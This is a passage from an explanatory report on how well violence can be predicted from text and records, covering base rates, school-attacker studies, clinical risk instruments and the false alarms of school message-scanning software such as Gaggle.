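3. Now the system has to estimate the trait from text, with a correlation of 0.4. The gap between the two groups shrinks to 0.4 of its former size, so the cut-off is 1.93 standard deviations above the violent group's average. Only 2.7% of them exceed it, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.7.

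The same steps give the other rows of this table. The last column assumes that one person in 1,000 will commit the act.

| Correlation between text score and trait | Violent people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (trait known exactly) | 9.2% | 1% | 9.2 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 1% | 5.2 | about 1 in 190 |
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 1% | 2.7 | about 1 in 370 |
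| 0.3 | 2.1% | 1% | 2.1 | about 1 in 470 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 1% | 1.7 | about 1 in 600 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the system would have to screen about 37,000 people to catch one of the 37 attackers among them, and it would also flag about 370 harmless people. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 0.01% of harmless people would raise the likelihood ratio to about 4.5, but the system would then miss more than 99.9% of the attackers.

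The example assumes that both groups' scores are spread equally around their averages. If a few attackers had extreme personalities, a high cut-off would identify them better than the table suggests. The example also assumes that text helps predict violence only by revealing the trait. That is often false, because people sometimes write about what they intend to do, and using that evidence doesn't require inferring their personality.

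### The search for a profile of school attackers

After the school shootings of the 1990s, American investigators started with the attackers and looked for what they had in common.

The FBI published *The School Shooter: A Threat Assessment Perspective*, by its agent Mary Ellen O'Toole, in 2000. It drew on 18 cases, including a few plots that the police had stopped. O'Toole listed traits and circumstances, from a pupil's personality to his family and friends, for schools to consider only when assessing a pupil who had already made a threat. She warned against using the list to pick out future shooters, since many pupils who would never hurt anyone would match parts of it.

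In a later, larger study, the U.S. Secret Service (2002) and the Department of Education examined 37 attacks by 41 pupils between 1974 and 2000. Researchers went through police, school and court records and interviewed ten of the attackers. They wanted to know what the attackers had done and said beforehand, and whether anyone could have noticed.

The US Secret Service found "no accurate or useful profile" of a school shooter, according to a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The attackers' personalities and social circumstances differed too much. The Secret Service later examined 41 more attacks, from 2008 to 2017, and again concluded that no profile existed (Randall, 2019, *7 takeaways from U.S. Secret Service report on targeted school violence*).

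A profile can fail because attackers have little in common, as these studies found, or because many other students share the same traits. Most school attackers have been boys, for example, but about half of all students are boys, so a boy's chance of being an attacker is at most twice the average student's. Traits such as loneliness or a love of violent games are also common among other students, so they have the same weakness.

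A combination of traits might distinguish attackers from other pupils better, but these studies couldn't test whether one does because they examined attackers without a comparable group of ordinary pupils. There were also far too few cases, just 41 attackers over 26 years in a country with tens of millions of pupils, to find such a combination and then test it on new cases.

### What attackers say and do beforehand

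The 2002 study found that the attackers had more in common in what they had done than in who they were. They had thought about and prepared for their attacks, and other people could see some of this. Almost all had behaved in ways that seriously concerned at least one adult, and many had concerned three or more, according to the U.S. Secret Service. Those who told someone about their plans often gave details. Most attackers got their weapons from their own home or a relative's.

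O'Toole used the term "leakage" for cases in which a pupil reveals, on purpose or not, thoughts or intentions that may point to a coming attack. The pupil might boast to a friend, write an essay, draw a picture or warn someone to stay at home on a certain day. Leakage differs from a threat because the intended victim need never hear of it.

Threat assessors now look for other warning behaviours. Fixation is a preoccupation with a person or cause that grows until work and friendships suffer. Identification means someone starts to see himself as a soldier or avenger, or models himself on an earlier attacker. Plenty of people are obsessed with a celebrity or fascinated by Columbine, so assessors want to know whether the interest is growing and whether the person has begun to act on it.

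The American forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy combined such signs in the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which assessors use on people who have already come to the authorities' attention. Its eight warning behaviours, which suggest that an attack may be near, include leakage, fixation, identification, a direct threat and research or preparation for an attack. Its ten longer-term characteristics include a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, thwarted career goals and dependence on an online community. The checklist keeps these characteristics separate from the warning behaviours because most of them also apply to many peaceful people.

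In Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, Meloy says that different assessors using his checklist reach very similar ratings, that it can distinguish attackers from non-attackers, and that no other available tool for assessing terrorist suspects has better scientific support. He is judging his own instrument, although he also points to independent studies. He describes much of the evidence as "postdictive", meaning that researchers applied the checklist to people after they already knew who had attacked. Warning signs are easier to find in a person's file when the reader knows that the person went on to attack.

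The comparison groups matter even more. Blue Line, a Canadian magazine for police officers, lists two of the validation studies. One compared school shooters with "other students of concern", and the other terrorist attackers with other subjects of national security concern. Both titles claim only that some warning behaviours or indicators distinguished the groups.

Comparing attackers with other worrying people is right for an investigator. Her files are full of worrying people and she needs to know which of them to worry about most, so a sign that separates attackers from the rest is more useful to her than one that separates them from the public. But these studies never examined ordinary users, so a company can't learn from them how often the same sign appears among its own users. The two groups in the files are also less distinct than they look, because the police may have stopped some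 of the people who did not attack.

Meloy also took part in a study of 125 lone-actor terrorists that traced the order in which the signs appeared. Knowing that order can help an assessor judge how far along someone is. Everyone in the study attacked, so it can't show how many people go through the early stages and then stop.

### Most attackers leak, but most people who leak never attack

After an attack, reporters often find that the attacker had told a friend or posted about it beforehand. This doesn't show that anyone who says such things is probably dangerous, just as bullied pupils wouldn't be likely to attack even if most attackers had been bullied.

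In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 people are future attackers. Suppose, using invented rates, that eight of the ten say something beforehand that sounds like a plan, and that 2% of everyone else says something similar in the same year as a boast, a joke or an outburst.

| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says something that sounds like a plan | 8 | 200 | 208 |
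| Does not | 2 | 9,790 | 9,792 |

Among attackers, 80% leaked. Among people who said something of the kind, 8 out of 208 attacked, or about 4%. In symbols:

P(attack | leak) = P(leak | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(leak) = 0.8 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0208 ≈ 0.04

The bar means "given". The two conditional probabilities would be equal only if attacks and leaks were equally common, but here leaks are about 20 times as common as attacks.

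In these examples, leakage (telling other people about an intention to commit violence) is a far better sign than personality, with a likelihood ratio of 40 against 2.7 for a trait estimated from text. A headteacher who hears of such a remark should not ignore it, but she should expect to find, nearly every time, that the pupil was not going to act on it.

The strength of this sign depends on the 2%, which is the number researchers know least about. They can search attackers' police files for leaks, but nobody compiles a file on a boy who said he'd blow up the school and then didn't. Other signs have the same problem, and some researchers have begun asking members of the public about the risk factors previously recorded in lone-actor terrorists, to see how common those factors are in people who have attacked nobody.

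The research on leakage also deals mainly with people telling other people what they intend to do. A friend knows whether the speaker always talks like that, whether he was laughing and whether his father owns a gun, and threat assessment teams can ask the friend. Software that finds the same sentence in a chat lacks this context, so the sentence may have a much lower likelihood ratio than if a friend had reported it.

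### Why software struggles with violent text

Developers can't easily train software to predict attacks directly, because so few people write something alarming and then attack. Usually they train it on texts that people have labelled as threatening or harmless, so it learns to predict the label. It may do this very well and still reveal almost nothing about who will attack, since people would rightly label the Namyangju man's message as a threat.

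The labels are also unreliable. People often disagree about what counts as violent content, as Myers and Gao (2025) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*. Slang from a community the labeller doesn't know makes the problem worse.

Myers and Gao tested how language models respond to everyday conflict. They took ten short scenes from a questionnaire that social scientists had developed with Canadian offenders and other residents, and asked six models to answer as people of different races, ages and American counties. Every model always chose the most passive of ten listed responses, which ranged from ignoring the other person to hitting him. For five models, they also calculated whether the model gave the highest probability to a violent, a non-violent or a pacifist answer. The violent answer was the most likely 77% of the time for a version of DeepSeek and 13% of the time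 for a version of Llama.

The models also rated 15-year-olds as less likely to choose violence than people of 25 or 35, the reverse of what criminologists find. Myers and Gao advise street violence prevention programmes not to use language models to detect violence for now. Their experiment is only indirect evidence, since it tested how models respond to a conflict and not whether they can recognise a dangerous message, and most of the models were small. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that responds politely also judges accurately who is violent.

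Fiction is hard to screen because a good thriller contains everything a threat detector is designed to flag: a named target, a weapon, a date and a motive. A capable model can often recognise a novel, especially if it has the earlier chapters, but it can't tell whether the author also intends violence. Screening fiction will therefore flag novelists, but if the software exempts all of it, someone planning an attack will learn to present his questions as research for a story.

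The evidence that a threat is a joke is often outside the text. Two friends who have threatened to murder each other every day for years would never take the words seriously, but a stranger reading one message might. People also type violent words that aren't their own. A pupil may paste in a rap lyric or a passage from a terrorist's manifesto for a history essay, and a frightened woman may copy out a threat from her ex-husband to ask what she should do. In these cases, the software may well detect the violence correctly but attribute it to the wrong person.

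Better language models should reduce all of these mistakes, because they are largely failures to understand who is speaking and why. Threats made in anger are harder to assess. A man who types that he will kill his boss may mean it at that moment, and a model that understood him perfectly would classify the threat as sincere. But the message doesn't show whether he will still mean it the next morning, and he may not know himself.

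## How often predictions of violence have proved right

If a man writes that he will kill his boss, nobody who takes the threat seriously would leave him alone to see whether he meant it, although that would be the surest way to find out.

### Why mistakes stay hidden

Predictions of violence have a selective-outcome problem, because researchers can check them only against what people later do, and the predictions often determine who has the chance to be violent.

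When police act on a prediction of violence and no attack follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Suppose a company reports 200 users to the police in a year, officers visit all of them, and none attacks anyone. The records would be the same whether the visits prevented 200 attacks or frightened 200 harmless people. The lack of attacks therefore supports neither the company's claim of success nor its critics' claim of 200 false alarms. To tell which is right, somebody would have to know what similar users did when nobody visited them.

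Mistaken predictions are even harder to detect when the people judged dangerous are locked up. Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners, frees 600 and keeps 400 as too dangerous, and that 60 of those freed attack someone while 300 of those kept would have harmed nobody. The board will read about the 60 in the newspapers but will never find out about the 300. A board that hears only about the people it wrongly released will probably release fewer over time.

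Successful intervention also distorts the records that developers use to build prediction software. If a school sends every pupil who writes about guns to a counsellor, and the counselling works, its files will contain no attacks by those pupils. A program trained on those files will treat such writing as harmless.

To get round this, researchers need to study people who left custody even though experts had judged them dangerous. American court rulings in 1966 and 1971 created two such groups.

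### The Baxstrom and Dixon patients

Johnnie Baxstrom was 41 when police in Rochester, New York, arrested him for assault in 1958. He was sentenced to up to three years in prison, and during that time the state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ended in December 1961, but Dannemora kept him because state psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. He wrote his own petition to the courts, and in 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without a proper review of whether he was still dangerous.

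New York then had to move 967 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to 18 ordinary ones. Steadman, a sociologist in the state's mental health department, and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four years. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* describes what became of them. The receiving hospitals had expected trouble, so they set up secure wards and taught their staff judo, according to *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, a 1978 review by Monahan, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine.

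The judo training for hospital staff proved largely unnecessary. In a sample of 246 files, 20% of the patients assaulted someone, inside or outside hospital, over four years. Only 26 of the 967 patients returned to a hospital for the criminally insane. The ordinary hospitals discharged about half of the patients at some point, including 121 from the sample, who spent an average of nearly two and a half years outside. Police arrested 21 of the 121 and courts convicted nine, only one of them for a violent act by Monahan's count. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) found that after four years 3% of the whole group were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane and 14% had died.

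If keeping someone in Dannemora counts as predicting that he would attack people, about 80% of the predictions were wrong. But the psychiatrists had not made a forecast for each patient. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in these hospitals, and Steadman warned that they were unlike the younger people then entering them.

The psychiatrists' judgment did have some value, though. In the two years before the ruling they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of those had an assault on record over the following four years. In the two groups combined, the psychiatrists had held back about 90% of the patients who went on to assault someone, but also about 70% of those who didn't, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.3. That may overstate their accuracy, because the approved patients were around ten years older and older people are less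 violent anyway.

Even with hindsight, Steadman and Cocozza could not do much better. The 26 patients who went back were younger than the rest (33 on average, against 47) and had worse criminal records, but more than 90% of the patients with records that bad never went back. In another analysis, they looked at patients under 50 with fairly serious records and found at least two harmless patients for every dangerous one. They concluded that the best strategy was still to predict that nobody would be dangerous.

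Five years later, a patient named Dixon and others won a similar case in Pennsylvania, and 438 people then left the state's hospital for mentally disordered offenders. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby found that 14% of them injured somebody within four years, a result that Monahan called remarkably similar to New York's.

### One prediction in three

Monahan reviewed the two court cases alongside other attempts to check predictions of violence. The last column below shows the outcomes for people judged safe by the same experts or by experts at the same institutions.

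| Group | Number predicted dangerous | Years followed | Violent, if predicted dangerous | Violent, if predicted safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California parolees | 1,630 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Offenders examined by Kozol's team | 49 | 5 | 35% | 8% |
| Patuxent Institution, Maryland (any offence) | 221 | 3 | 46% | 7% |
| Baxstrom patients, New York | 967 | 4 | 20% | 6% |
| Dixon patients, Pennsylvania | 438 | 4 | 14% | no comparison |
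| New York defendants unfit for trial (violent rearrest) | 96 | 3 | 14% | 16% |

Staff used case histories and psychiatric reports to label one parolee in five as potentially aggressive. In the next year, 3.1 per 1,000 of those labelled committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the others. There were 326 wrong labels for every right one.

Harry Kozol's team made far better predictions, using far more thorough assessments. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each offender separately, and the team gave him a battery of tests and compiled his full history. Offenders the team called dangerous were more than four times as likely to commit a serious assault as those it called safe. The team was still wrong about two out of three of those it called dangerous.

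The objection that the Baxstrom patients were simply too old to hurt anyone applies less to the New York defendants, whose average age Steadman gave as 30. Two psychiatrists had assessed each defendant for dangerousness, and after release those judged dangerous were slightly less likely than the others to be rearrested for violence.

Most of these studies relied on arrests and hospital records, which miss unreported violence, so some of the people counted as false positives surely hurt someone. But counting that violence would also raise the figures in the last column of the table.

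*Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (Monahan, 1981), a handbook for clinicians, reported that in the best research then available, psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence. The figure is for predictions over several years about institutionalized patients who had a psychiatric diagnosis and had already been violent, although people often quote it as a general accuracy rate. Accuracy was well below one in three for several of the groups in the table.

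### The psychiatrist who was "one hundred percent" sure

Two years later the Supreme Court had to consider that number in the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murdering a police officer. Under Texas law he could be sentenced to death only if the jurors also found a probability that he would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. His four earlier convictions were all for non-violent offences. The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, neither of whom had examined him. The prosecutor described a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history and asked what such a man would do. Grigson put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute", and the jury took an hour to decide.

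The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), telling the U.S. Supreme Court that about two out of three of psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence are wrong and that psychiatrists have no special skill at making them. The majority let the testimony stand. In a footnote, they quoted Monahan's one-in-three finding and observed that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". They reasoned that judges predict behaviour when they grant bail, as parole boards do in their decisions, and that if jurors may predict violence, it would make little sense to bar psychiatrists from trying. They added that the defence could call its own experts and let the jury decide whom to believe.

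Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that a layman with the right statistics could do at least as well as a psychiatrist, and that jurors would believe a doctor because he was a doctor. He also wrote that psychiatrists probably overpredict violence because they fear being blamed if they help to free someone who then kills. The parole board in the earlier example faces the same pressure.

Blackmun had the stronger argument about the evidence. The majority trusted cross-examination to expose a bad forecast, but Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at the trial. The jurors never heard what one psychiatrist said at a later hearing, that if a colleague claimed to be 100% sure about a patient he hadn't examined, "we would kick him off the staff". Still, Blackmun went slightly beyond the research when he gave the two doctors at most a one-in-three chance of being right. The studies behind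 that figure covered mentally ill patients with violent pasts, and Barefoot was not a patient and was not known to be violent before the murder.

Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, writes that the ruling in Barefoot's case has drawn wider criticism than any other modern ruling on criminal procedure.

### Better than chance, but not by much

The research of the 1970s had left many psychologists thinking that clinicians predicted violence no better than chance. Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner tested this in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (1993). Clinicians in the psychiatric emergency department of a large city hospital rated how likely each patient was to be violent in the next six months. The researchers took 357 patients whose risk of violence worried the clinicians and matched each with a patient of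 the same sex and race and a similar age whose risk did not. They then interviewed the patients and people who knew them and checked official records, so they learned about much violence that never reached the police.

Of the patients clinicians had been concerned about, 53% were violent within six months, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians' concern therefore had some predictive value, but their predictions about women were no better than chance.

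In this matched sample, the clinicians flagged about 60% of the patients who became violent and about 42% of those who didn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.4, only slightly higher than the Baxstrom psychiatrists' ratio of roughly 1.3. A much larger share of the flags was correct than in the older studies, mainly because violence was so common in this sample. More than a third of the patients who weren't flagged hurt or attacked someone within six months.

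### How a file becomes a score

Clinicians who predict violence usually weigh whatever strikes them about a case. A statistical prediction uses the same few facts for everyone and combines them by a fixed rule. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* urged clinicians to borrow from the statistical approach by starting from the base rate and adjusting it only as far as the evidence justifies. If 10% of a group will be violent and the evidence about one member is unreliable, the estimate for that person should stay close to 10%.

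The handbook also describes an experiment in which Bartlett and Green asked psychologists to predict students' marks, first from four facts about each student and then from the same four plus 18 more. The psychologists did worse with 22 facts than with four, but felt more confident. A reviewer who reads someone's entire chat history may well also become more confident but less accurate.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a purely statistical instrument. Its Canadian developers studied about 600 men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, 31% of whom committed new violence over about seven years. They chose 12 facts about the men that were related to reoffending, including a psychopathy score, behaviour at primary school, alcohol problems and age at the time of the offence. A feature adds about one point for every five percentage points that the reoffending rate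 among men with it was above the 31% average, and subtracts points in the same way if the rate was below average. If 46% of the men with a feature reoffended, it adds three points, and if 21% did, it subtracts two. Schizophrenia lowers the score, because men with that diagnosis reoffended less often than the other patients. The total places a person in one of nine bands, and each band has the reoffending rate that the developers found for the men in it.

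The Historical, Clinical and Risk Management-20 (HCR-20) relies more on the assessor's judgement. Ten of its 20 items concern the person's past, such as earlier violence, five concern their present state of mind, and five concern their future circumstances, such as whether they will have support. In earlier versions, assessors scored each item 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Researchers add up the points to test the instrument, but assessors are supposed to use the items as a guide and then judge whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

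Defenders of such instruments point out that courts and hospitals can't avoid predicting. Somebody has to decide whether a patient goes home, and without an instrument that decision rests on a tired doctor's impression. An instrument at least ensures that every assessor looks at the same things, and anyone can check the assessment afterwards. Formulas have also generally matched or beaten clinicians, as in the roughly 60 comparisons that Livermore and colleagues knew of in 1968. For violence, the early results were mixed. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* reports that statistical methods ranged from much worse to much better than clinicians, depending on what counted as violence. It adds that a clinician may do better when something rare comes up that no formula allows for. One example might be a patient who has just bought a gun.

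### What the instruments achieve

In a 2012 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and his colleagues pooled studies of the most widely used instruments. The studies covered 73 samples and 24,827 people, nearly a quarter of whom offended again over an average of about four years. For the instruments designed to predict violence, the median positive predictive value was 41%, so in a typical study most of the people rated as dangerous committed no known violence. The median negative predictive value, the share of people rated as safe who committed no known violence, was 91%.

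That second figure is the defenders' best evidence. Suppose one in five of a hospital's patients would be violent if released. If the hospital released only those whom a typical instrument rated as safe, about two thirds of the total, about one in eleven of them would be violent. This would benefit people who would otherwise stay locked up out of caution, as the Baxstrom patients did.

Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods Used in*, the *BMJ* paper, suggested that psychologists would predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. But the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) already includes psychopathy.

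A prediction can also fail because the instrument predicts a different outcome from the one the institution acts on. Medical Xpress' *Conditional release programs often work for criminally insane* (2018) covers a study of 238 Americans whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity and later released under supervision. The HCR-20 was poor at predicting who would be locked up again. People were usually sent back because their mental health worsened or they broke a rule, such as a ban on alcohol, and seldom because they committed a new crime. The supervision may also have prevented some of the violence that the HCR-20 had correctly predicted, another example of the selective-outcome problem.

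There is little sign that accuracy has improved much since 2012. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the tools that secure hospitals use on the patients they discharge, because staff were using them routinely while the extent and quality of the evidence was still uncertain. Some newer work covers much shorter periods. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, a 2025 review, examined tools for judging whether a teenager in an institution will be violent within a day. This is easier because staff see the teenager constantly and soon find out whether they were right, but an AI company has neither advantage with its users.

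Machine learning has not yet improved this record either. Most flags were still wrong in the 53 machine-learning studies of suicide prediction that Spittal and colleagues pooled in 2025. Today's best models could certainly get more out of a patient's file than a 12-item formula does. But to show that they predict violence better, researchers would have to follow people for years, and they would still see outcomes only for those who had been released.

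Even the disappointing results in this research come from groups in which violence is common. *Assessing the Risk of Violence in Psychiatric Outpatients*, a Canadian thesis on the HCR-20, reported that no validated instrument existed for ordinary psychiatric patients, let alone for people who are not patients. The more recent *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* notes that most of the research still concerns offenders and patients in secure hospitals.

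In a group where 20% will be violent, an instrument with Fazel's median results identifies about 70% of the violent people and wrongly flags about 25% of the rest. Even if it worked as well in a school of 10,000 pupils with ten future attackers, it would find seven of the ten and flag about 2,500 harmless pupils. Its negative predictive value would rise to more than 99.9%, but declaring every pupil safe without testing anyone would give almost as high a value.

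## What happened when schools scanned pupils' messages

Thousands of American school districts use software to scan what every pupil writes on school accounts and devices. The software checks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and drug use as well as violence, and most published figures combine all of these.

### From a pupil's document to a phone call

Gaggle, one of the best-known vendors, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). It scans the emails, documents, chat messages and calendar entries in a pupil's school account day and night, wherever the pupil logs in, and can also monitor web browsing. Lawrence Public Schools, a district in Kansas, assured parents that Gaggle does not monitor home computers, but added that it monitors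 all content whenever a pupil is logged in to a district account.

Gaggle's software checks text against a list of blocked words, including profanity and references to violence, according to the law journal article *Beyond the Classroom*. It also uses machine learning. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes the next steps. An employee reads the flagged item and the text around it, then either dismisses it or passes it to a colleague, who decides how serious and urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school if the matter can wait and phones if someone seems to be in immediate danger. It calls the police itself only when a child's life appears to be at risk and nobody at the school has answered after three attempts. Gaggle says this happens in about 0.41% of incidents.

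Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) and a press release from Gaggle (2025) give totals for the 2024–25 school year:

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Items the software scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items an employee reviewed | 8.7 million | 1 in 790 |
| Incidents sent to schools | 482,203 | 1 in 18 |
| Emergency calls to schools | 26,855 | 1 in 18 |

So the reviewers threw out about 94% of what reached them.

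GoGuardian, a rival, says its product Beacon analyses searches, web pages, Gmail and Outlook messages, and conversations on AI chat sites. Its models were trained on examples labelled by people with experience of mental health risks. Alerts go to chosen school staff with screenshots and browsing history, and the staff decide what to do. In one plan, a specialist reviews alerts before the school gets a call, but GoGuardian describes this service as covering active suicide planning. The first person to judge a possible threat of violence may therefore be a teacher or administrator.

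### How many alerts were wrong

Vendors don't publish the share of their alerts that schools find mistaken, so outsiders have to get it from the districts, as the Associated Press did in Lawrence through a public records request. Lurye (2025) reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms set off by homework. The principal's office called in pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as containing nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the files from their accounts, but some pupils had copies, which showed that the software was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

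Yet Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, a current sales page, advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" without defining the term. If the figure is the share of harmless items that Gaggle reports, almost any result would meet it, because even if all 482,203 incidents had been mistakes, they would have been only 0.007% of the items scanned. If it is the share of alerts that are wrong, the Lawrence officials found a figure more than 60 times as high. A head teacher reading the page would probably assume the second meaning.

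The remaining third of the Lawrence alerts weren't all correct predictions of violence. Officials judged only whether each alert raised a real concern, which might be drugs or a nude photograph, so nobody knows how many of those pupils would have hurt anyone.

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of everyone enrolled. That matches the false-positive rate of the hypothetical software that screened 10,000 people, but Gaggle's flags covered every kind of concern. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four pupils. One girl there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The rate may be higher there because pupils who write a lot of fiction give the software more to flag, though the district's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

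Kate Prince and others at the digital rights group EFF studied GoGuardian using tens of thousands of results from schools, and concluded that false positives far outnumbered correct flags. They assessed whether the websites it flagged were harmful, so their result is weak evidence of how well it recognises threats.

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that the scanning violates their rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches. The district then replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the switch did not end the case, as The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports, though she dismissed the claims of those who had graduated. In June she found that the district had not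 acted in good faith when it delayed releasing records about the monitoring. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) quotes her calling its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". The fees came to more than $113,000, according to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, and a jury trial is due in January 2027.

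### What schools and police did with the alerts

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at a middle school in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. One asked about her plans for Thursday, and she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

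Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school had misused the product and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. When her parents sued, the school board argued that it had to call the police whether or not the threat was serious. In November 2024, Judge Aleta Trauger refused to dismiss the whole case. ProPublica reports that she thought this reading of the law "leads to absurdity", because adults assessing the threat should consider how implausible it is that a middle school pupil would kill all Mexicans. A rule like the one the board described removes the last human check on false positives before they reach the police.

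The software can also pick up words that a pupil never sent. A boy in Marana, Arizona, was at home before school, drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade, read it aloud to his mother in a silly voice and deleted it. The principal phoned within an hour. The boy's mother explained, and he had no disciplinary record, but the school suspended him, according to EFF's account of its brief in the family's lawsuit. The case was still undecided in September, according to *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026). Research on leakage concerns people who reveal their intentions to others. A sentence deleted before anyone else can read it is a different kind of evidence, and may even show that the writer reconsidered.

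Alerts about a pupil's mental health can also lead to police involvement. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities force a mental health examination on someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. The alerts may have saved some of these children's lives and needlessly frightened others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

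In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, 44% of teachers said that police had contacted at least one pupil at their school because of flagged behaviour, according to WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia. That could mean one pupil per school or dozens, so it is unclear how often the police get involved nationally.

### Few false flags, but most flags false

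An outside test of a different product shows how a vendor and a school can both be right about the same software. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that checks messages for youth platforms, on 2,332 invented messages and conversations. They were in English, Ukrainian, or a mix of either with the other or with Russian. About half were harmful. Most of the rest, such as a bank's genuine warning or friends joking about a bet, closely resembled harmful ones.

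On the English texts, the service flagged 85% to 94% of harmful cases and 0% to 4.3% of harmless ones, depending on the category. Those are good results for text designed to fool it, but half of the test cases were harmful, whereas hardly any messages on a real platform are. Tuzhykov therefore calculated the results if 1% of messages were harmful. The table applies his error rates to 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, for the three categories in which the service made any false flags. Social engineering means tricking people into handing over passwords or access, and money mules move stolen money through their own accounts.

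| Category | Correct flags | False flags | Flags correct at 1% | Flags correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 93 | 426 | 18% | 96% |
| Bullying | 89 | 168 | 35% | 98% |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94 | 168 | 36% | 98% |

The software is equally accurate in the last two columns. With its likelihood ratio of about 22 for social engineering, most of its flags are correct when half the messages are harmful, but fewer than half are correct when only 1% of messages are harmful.

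The service flagged no harmless English text in the other three categories. But each category had fewer than 120 harmless cases, so the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%, in which case only about one flag in five would be correct.

The six categories did not include violence, which is much rarer than 1%. If one message in 100,000 came from someone planning an attack, and a detector were as accurate as the bullying one, one flag in 1,900 would be correct. Tuzhykov points out that ordinary messages would probably produce fewer false flags than his deliberately difficult examples. However, language models wrote all of the text, and the service did worse on a small sample from a model that had written none of the main set. A company that Tuteliq had engaged for the purpose funded the study, although Tuzhykov designed and ran the test himself.

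His most worrying result for schools was that the service caught only 64% of messages in which bystanders reported ongoing harm, compared with 95% of messages from perpetrators. He didn't use the settings the service offers for bystander reports, which might have helped. Still, bystanders who spoke up exposed every foiled school plot in the Secret Service's study.

### Counting the lives saved

Some pupils have benefited. A counsellor in Vancouver gets three or four Gaggle alerts a month and says parents often had no idea their child was struggling. In another district, near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking asked for help by writing messages for the staff member who read the alerts. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle (2021) gave American senators several similar accounts from schools.

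The vendors' totals are much harder to believe. Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 lives in 2024–25 and more than 6,300 over five years, while GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has kept 18,623 pupils from physical harm since March 2020. EFF objects that Gaggle designed its own measure. Among 6 million pupils, 1,088 lives in a year is about 18 per 100,000, which is higher than the suicide rate for the American population as a whole, even though schoolchildren kill themselves less often than adults do. So Gaggle's figure can hardly be a count of pupils who would otherwise have died. It is more likely a count of pupils in a serious crisis whom somebody reached.

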